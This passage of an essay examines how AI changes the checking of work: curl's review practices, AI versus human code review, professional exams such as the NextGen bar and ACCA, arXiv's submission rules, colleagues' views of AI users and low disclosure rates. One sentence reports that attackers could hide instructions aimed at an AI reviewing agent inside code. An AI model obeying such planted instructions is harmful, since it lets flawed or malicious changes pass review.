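In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. The maintainers used the time to rest and to review a backlog of proposed improvements. *What the bliss taught us* (2026), written on the day they reopened, calls the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. No emergency arose and no paying customer complained. But the bugs that people would have reported in July were still there in August, and Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of the pause.

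### Whose work to read, and when

A project with too few reviewers can reduce what they have to read by refusing contributions from people it doesn't know, or by keeping a list of contributors whom a trusted member has vouched for. Stenberg's bans failed because a banned person could open a new account in a minute. A list fixes this problem because the new account would also need someone else to vouch for it, which is harder to arrange.

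curl's records give an idea of the cost. In those first five and a half years it paid 69 rewards to 27 people. Five of them earned 44 of the rewards, and one, Harry Sintonen, earned 25. If curl had listened only to those five, it would have missed 25 rewarded findings from 22 other people. And it could hardly have picked the five in advance, since Sintonen was also a newcomer to the programme when he sent his first report.

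It is more reasonable for maintainers to refuse strangers' pull requests than their vulnerability reports, because refusing a new feature only leaves users without it, while refusing a true report leaves them with the vulnerability. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg gives this risk as his reason for reading AI-assisted reports, though many people have urged him not to.

Filtering pull requests takes curl's maintainers less effort. About 200 automatic jobs test each one, and the maintainers needn't look at it until every job passes. Stenberg said in January that, because of this, AI-written pull requests had not become the problem for curl that they had for other projects. Like Lean's kernel, the tests apply fixed rules, so a fluent explanation doesn't affect the results, though they check only what somebody thought to test.

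AI review can serve as another filter. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors deal with an AI reviewer's comments before asking a colleague to review the code. This puts the work on the person who created it, which the courts have found hard to arrange for lawyers. The colleague also reads the code without a list of suspicious lines, which avoids the narrowing of attention that Tufano and colleagues saw. The weakness is that the same model may both write and review the code.

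curl's reviewers work in the opposite order. On a complicated change, Stenberg says, the AI reviewers can often still find a problem or two after the humans have run out of objections, and the AI is right more often than not. He nevertheless considers human reviews much better, because they catch other things and keep the design consistent. Nothing prevents a project from doing both, with one AI review for the author at the start and another, from a different model, after the human has finished.

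### Was human review always the weak point?

Some companies have concluded that people should stop reading code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the software company StrongDM to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, and Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, instead require a human to review every change.

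The case against human review is stronger than it may sound. In Tufano and colleagues' study, developers working alone found half of the problems planted in small programs. Half the bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection had got past the original review. Appajodu and Boyapati acknowledge that large pull requests got superficial reviews long before AI. If AI already finds 72% of known bugs and gained 24 points in five months, it may soon be hard to justify making every change wait for human review.

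But these figures don't compare people and AI on the same task. Tufano and colleagues planted many style and structure issues along with the bugs, and Yang and colleagues chose half their bugs because a person had caught them. The July system missed a fifth of that half. A team that replaced its human reviewers with AI would start missing such bugs, and it could catch the extra bugs the AI finds by using both. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found fewer defects after release in software that more people had helped review.

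*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents supersede human inspection. To address the risk that an AI reviewer will overlook the kind of mistake an AI author makes, it proposes having several agents review each change, possibly with different models, and requiring them to agree. That should help with ordinary programming errors, but it would do little for the late fee, because adding models doesn't help if none of them has been given the contract. The paper also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

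Companies can supply some of the missing knowledge by writing it down. Newman and colleagues found that developers considered documenting unwritten rules for AI tools among the most helpful measures. The more of a program's purpose is documented, the more of the review an AI system can do. For a small internal tool with good tests, it may be able to do the whole review.

Reviewing code also teaches reviewers how it works. Stenberg wants to know how curl works, even if he can't remember every detail, because it helps him find the causes of bugs and make better design decisions. A company whose engineers never read its code would have to rely on AI for both tasks, even when the AI can't explain why the program has failed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for researchers to follow AI-written changes after they are merged and record later defects and repairs. Until someone does this for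 projects with and without human reviewers, neither StrongDM nor Debian has results that can settle the argument.

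## Exams, licences and reputation: judging who is competent

Most people who rely on professional work can't check it themselves. A client can rarely tell whether a legal brief is sound, so they rely on a judgement about the lawyer, either formal, such as a licence, or informal, such as a colleague's recommendation. AI makes both kinds of judgement less reliable, because people who work well without it don't always work well with it, and vice versa.

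### What an exam score predicts

The validity of a test is how well its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. A driving test is valid if people who pass it go on to drive safely. Most professional exams test what candidates can do alone, which used to be close to how they would work. If a new lawyer is going to draft most documents with AI, an unaided exam still measures what the lawyer can do alone, but an employer may draw the wrong conclusion from the score about how well the lawyer will do the job.

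Suppose three candidates, Ruiz, Shah and Lund, answer 100 questions alone, and then 100 similar questions with the same AI system. The AI answers 80 of the second set correctly and 20 wrongly, and the candidates can keep or replace each answer. Then

score with AI = correct AI answers kept + wrong AI answers put right

| Candidate (invented figures) | Score alone | Correct AI answers kept, of 80 | Wrong AI answers put right, of 20 | Score with AI |
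|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | 80 | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Shah | 70 | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Lund | 60 | 80 | 6 | 86 |

The ranking reverses. Ruiz replaces 12 correct AI answers with wrong ones, which cancels out the 12 errors she fixes. The clinicians at Penda Health in Nairobi who ignored good advice had a similar problem. Lund knows least but never replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one. If the AI improved to 95 correct answers, and everyone kept the same proportion of its correct answers and fixed the same proportion of its errors, the scores would be about 84, 92 and 97, so Lund's lead would grow.

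An employer who wants the most correct answers on an ordinary day should therefore hire Lund. But if the system goes down, Ruiz gets 80 right and Lund gets 60. Ruiz also fixes twice as many of the AI's errors, which may matter more than the total if a single error can kill a patient. She would also be better at checking Lund's work. Lund passes on 14 wrong answers, all of which came from the AI. At their usual rates, Ruiz would catch about eight of these and Shah about six, though errors that one person has already missed are probably harder to spot than most.

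A single pass mark can't show an employer both how well graduates work with the usual AI tools and whether they could catch the tools' mistakes. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) reports a university provost's view that "going analogue" tests students' skills poorly, a response to a regulator's warning that assessments in the sector were "not fit for purpose". The provost is right if a university wants to measure how graduates will perform with the tools, but an exam without AI is more informative about who could catch the tools' mistakes.

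Allowing AI in exams also creates a validity problem, because the score depends partly on the model. A licence can last for decades, while a model may be out of date within a year. Examiners could partly avoid this by giving every candidate the same AI-written draft with known errors and asking them to find the errors. Candidates wouldn't need a subscription, and the score would directly measure the skill needed to check AI output. Examiners would still have to update the errors as AI systems began to make different ones.

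### Testing the person, or the person with a tool

In July 2026 ten American jurisdictions, including Maryland, were the first to hold the NextGen bar exam, a new licensing exam for lawyers. According to Gayle and Acosta (2026), it is based on the beliefs that a bar exam should rely less on memorisation, test the skills lawyers use in practice, and remain fair, accessible and affordable. Their list of beliefs doesn't mention AI. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which develops the exam, chose the content after a nationwide study of what lawyers need in their first three years.

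The bar exam certifies the person who takes it. The Bar Examiner, NCBE's magazine, describes it as a test of whether a candidate can analyse facts, identify legal issues, apply standards and communicate, and as a way to assure the public that new lawyers can competently advise clients. The exam's move away from memorisation probably makes it more useful as AI spreads, because a lawyer can easily look up a rule but has to understand the problem to notice that an AI system has applied the wrong one.

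A study of what new lawyers do goes out of date when their work changes, and licensing exams change slowly. The guide NCBE updated in July 2026 covers the sittings up to February 2027, with no changes to policies, structure, content or scoring. Family law joins the exam in July 2028. Candidates need this stability to prepare, but it means a test of skill with any particular AI system would be out of date by the time anyone took it. That is a practical reason to keep testing people without AI, even if they will rarely work without it.

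The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), an international professional body, has also chosen to test people alone, and has become stricter about it by holding its session-based exams in exam centres since March 2026, except in countries where it has none. ACCA told students that it was worried about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves". According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, and ACCA said the rise of AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point".

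ACCA wants to know whose ability an exam score measures, and its decision doesn't mean that it wants accountants to work without AI. If some candidates secretly use AI in a remote exam, nobody can tell whether a given score reflects the candidate's ability alone or the candidate's ability with AI, so the exam certifies neither. If Lund cheated, he would get 86, compared with Ruiz's honest 80, and an employer would take both for unaided scores. The exception for countries without exam centres leaves some of this risk, since an employer may see the same qualification whether the holder took the exams remotely or at a centre.

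A software company that lets candidates use AI in a coding interview is testing the person and the tool together, which is closer to the job now that more than nine in ten developers use AI at least monthly. An interviewer who watches candidates work can see whether they question the AI's code, while one who judges only the finished program might unknowingly hire someone who accepts most of the AI's mistakes. If the company hires the wrong people, it can change the interview the next month. A licensing body has less room to experiment, because people it wrongly licenses may practise for decades.

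### Who may post on arXiv

arXiv, the preprint archive, doesn't license anyone, and its volunteer moderators don't referee papers. But a scientist who posts there gains some credibility, and in the past year arXiv has repeatedly tightened the conditions.

The preprint server arXiv first restricted types of paper that AI can easily imitate. Since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after they pass peer review at a journal or conference, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. Since 21 January 2026 arXiv has also required first-time authors to be endorsed by an established arXiv author in their field. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough, according to the science reporter Jones (2026).

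An institutional email address was a weak credential, since it showed only that a university had given someone an account. An endorsement is more personal, like the vouching lists that some open-source projects keep. Endorsers only have to confirm that the author or paper belongs in the field, not that the work is correct, so an endorsement certifies neither the person's own skill nor their skill with a tool. Monperrus, an arXiv author who endorses newcomers, asks for the full draft, skims it and runs it through an automated AI review, because he doesn't have time to read every paper in depth. His endorsement therefore depends partly on an AI review of a paper that AI may have helped to write.

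In May arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit AI output without checking it. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, some authors may submit only papers that have passed peer review, typically until they have had three such papers.

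The suspension rule punishes people for failing to read their own papers, whatever they used to write them. Like the phrases that ICML hid in its submissions, it mainly catches careless people. An author who removes the leftover notes and checks the references can still post a worthless paper. Sigurðsson says better detection is difficult because each tool takes work to test and deploy, and AI and its users soon change enough to make it obsolete.

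On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be an obvious limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so moderators could restrict the few people who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit uncertain. Submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and only two more years to reach 40,363.

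The cap treats three good papers from a careful author the same as three bad ones from a careless author, so it doesn't certify either author's competence. In the volume model, arXiv is limiting the number of pieces because it can't quickly raise the detection rate. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

Early results from the cap are not encouraging. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If those authors accounted for much of the total, the cap should have reduced it. But Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate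 rose by only about 1%. Some prolific authors may have asked co-authors to submit for them, or more submissions from other authors may have hidden a real fall. The quality of submissions could also have improved, which the total doesn't measure.

### How colleagues rate people who use AI

Once people have a licence, their careers depend heavily on what colleagues think of them. Doctors, for instance, send patients to specialists they trust. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues tested how AI use affects such opinions. They randomly assigned 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, 178 of them physicians, to read one of three versions of a short case. In every version a doctor assessed a patient with diabetes and recommended the same new drug. One version didn't mention AI. In another, the doctor used generative AI to verify the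 decision, and in the third, the doctor used it as the main decision aid.

| Average rating of the doctor | AI not mentioned | AI used to verify | AI as the main aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's overall healthcare experience (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

These are big differences. The skill rating fell by about 1.5 standard deviations when clinicians used AI as the main aid, and by about 0.6 when they used it to verify. Yet the clinicians considered AI mildly useful for making accurate assessments, rating it 4.30 on a scale where 4 is neutral, and rating a version customised for their institution 4.96.

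Some of the penalty may be for needing help at all. No version of the experiment included a doctor who consulted a textbook or a colleague, so it can't separate a dislike of AI from a low opinion of people who look things up. About 4,000 clinicians were invited, and those who replied may have had stronger views than the rest. They answered in August and September 2024, when fewer of them would have used AI tools themselves than now.

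The ratings may be fair. If AI supplied the recommendation, a good recommendation is weaker evidence of the doctor's own skill. The smaller penalty for using AI to verify also makes sense, because a doctor who decides before consulting the AI brings an independent opinion, as the German radiologists did when an alert appeared only after their own reading. But the clinicians also expected the patient to have a worse experience, even though the recommendation was the same.

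Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found a smaller penalty among software engineers. The engineers reviewed identical code but were told that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI. According to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), the 1,026 participants rated the programmer's competence at 6.80 on an 11-point scale without AI and 6.18 with it, a difference of 9% or 0.31 standard deviations. They rated the code itself almost the same either way (7.02 and 6.90).

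The competence rating fell by 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. That gap is less certain than the overall penalty. It is about 1.7 standard errors by a rough calculation from the published figures, so it could be due to chance. Acar and colleagues also report a larger penalty for older workers.

Whether the reviewers used AI themselves mattered more. Engineers who did applied no significant penalty, while those who didn't took off 0.90 points. Men who didn't use AI were hardest on women who did, taking off 1.79 points. Because the penalty came from non-users, it may have shrunk as they have become rare among programmers. At the company where the study took place, only 41% of engineers had tried its AI assistant by the end of 2024.

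Another test found a penalty for women in job applications, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Zehra Chatoo, a former Meta strategist who founded a think tank, sent reviewers identical AI-written résumés under the names Emily Clarke and James Clarke. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question whether Emily could be trusted, and twice as likely to doubt her competence, according to Fortune (2026). Both groups of reviewers knew AI had been used, and no résumés were presented as the candidates' own work for comparison, so the test can't show how much of the gap would exist without AI.

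Some engineers seem to avoid AI because they expect to be penalised. In a survey of 919 engineers, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty from their managers had adopted the AI assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. People who dislike AI for other reasons may also be more likely to expect a penalty, so fear may explain only part of this difference. Most engineers weren't very worried. On a seven-point scale, the expected penalty averaged 1.96 among women and 1.75 among men.

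### Few authors disclose AI use

People who expect a penalty can also use AI without disclosing it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals required authors to disclose AI use. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing.

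By early 2025 the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43%, from 0.01% two years before. He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers then showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. That ratio is rough because it compares the disclosure rate with the estimated share of AI-written content, which would be about 17%. The real gap could be larger, since many papers are only partly AI-written. It could also be smaller, because He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, while a few journals ask for them in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see.

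The journals' policies don't seem to have made much difference. AI-written text increased just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Roughly 70% of journals had a policy, and they published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, which is about what one would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure. The comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others. Many of the policies were also new, and papers take months to appear, so any effect may not have shown up yet.

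He and Bu suggest that authors may be unsure what they have to report, or may worry that editors and referees will think less of them. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) emphasised the second reason. He and Bu didn't ask the authors, but the experiments with clinicians and engineers suggest that the worry is reasonable. A critic named Glynn told The Scientist that he would call failing to disclose "a lie" rather than a "cautious approach", and that publishers should drop vague exceptions for "light editing". Clearer rules would help authors who are confused, but wouldn't remove the reputational penalty for disclosing.

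### Looking for the wrong errors

When authors hide their AI use, checkers also have a harder time deciding where to look for mistakes. People tend to make mistakes in the difficult or tedious parts of a job, such as a long calculation or an obscure exception to a rule. AI can also make mistakes in parts that an expert would almost never get wrong, such as the name of a case or the wording of a quotation. For this reason, lawyers who looked up only the citations that seemed doubtful missed invented ones.

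Suppose a checker has time to read either the difficult half of a report or the routine half, and finds every error in the half they read. The difficult half contains 80% of the errors in reports written without AI, and 30% in reports written with it. Half the reports are written with AI. These figures are invented, like those for the three candidates.

| | Reports written without AI | Reports written with AI | Average |
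|---|---|---|---|
| Checker doesn't know, reads the difficult half | 80% found | 30% found | 55% found |
| Checker knows, reads the half with more errors | 80% found | 70% found | 75% found |

A checker who knows whether the author used AI finds 20 percentage points more of the errors than one who doesn't, with the same time and skill. Knowing which tool the author used would also help, because the checker could then use a different one.

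An "AI used" label doesn't help much, since it could refer to corrected grammar or to an entire analysis. A note listing which parts the AI produced and what the author has checked would be more useful. In the engineers' experiment, the label changed reviewers' opinion of the author but hardly affected their opinion of the code. A company could therefore show such notes to reviewers and keep them out of performance assessments, although in a small team the same person may review the code and assess performance.

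Checkers could also treat all work as if AI had contributed. This would suit programming, where the assumption is usually right. In a profession where only half the members use AI, checkers would spend much of their time looking for AI errors in work that has none, but they could still run quick checks on all work, such as looking up citations.

### How juniors learn to judge

All of this assumes that some people can recognise errors, a skill professionals have traditionally learned by doing junior work. A new lawyer searched for cases and drafted memos, and a senior colleague corrected the work. Clients paid for much of it, so the training cost the firm fairly little.

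If AI can draft the memo for a few dollars, clients won't want to pay a junior to do it. The firm can still train people at its own expense, but they may leave for a competitor, so each firm is better off if the others do the training. The damage would take a long time to appear. If a lawyer needs ten years to become a trusted reviewer, a firm that halved its junior intake in 2026 would have its usual supply of new reviewers through 2035 and half as many from 2036. Training the missing reviewers would then take another ten years.

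The juniors whom firms do hire may also learn less if AI does the hard part of their work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with an AI assistant learned less than those without one, at least in the short term.

People who are less worried reply that much junior work was never designed to teach anything. A lawyer may learn a lot from drafting the first 20 memos of the same kind and very little from the next 200. AI can also provide more practice and quicker corrections than a busy senior colleague. Results from Penda's clinicians and the six Polish colonoscopy trainees give this view some support.

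The disagreement is about whether people can learn to find errors by examining finished work, or have to make and fix their own. If examining finished work is enough, a firm could have juniors review AI drafts with known errors and tell them what they missed, which might teach them faster than the old way. If it isn't, juniors will have to do some work by hand that AI could do more cheaply.

The reply is convincing about what AI could do for juniors, but less convincing about what most firms will do with it. Penda coached its clinicians one to one, and the trainees in Poland were on a course. A firm that buys AI to save juniors' time has no comparable plan for training them, and it saves less if it lets them spend that time practising.

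An exam taken without AI gives juniors a reason to learn the work themselves. But lawyers take the bar exam before they start to practise, so it can't measure the judgement they are supposed to acquire over the next ten years or show whether they have kept what they knew. A profession that depends on its senior members to catch AI's mistakes would have to test them again, on work with mistakes the examiners already know about.
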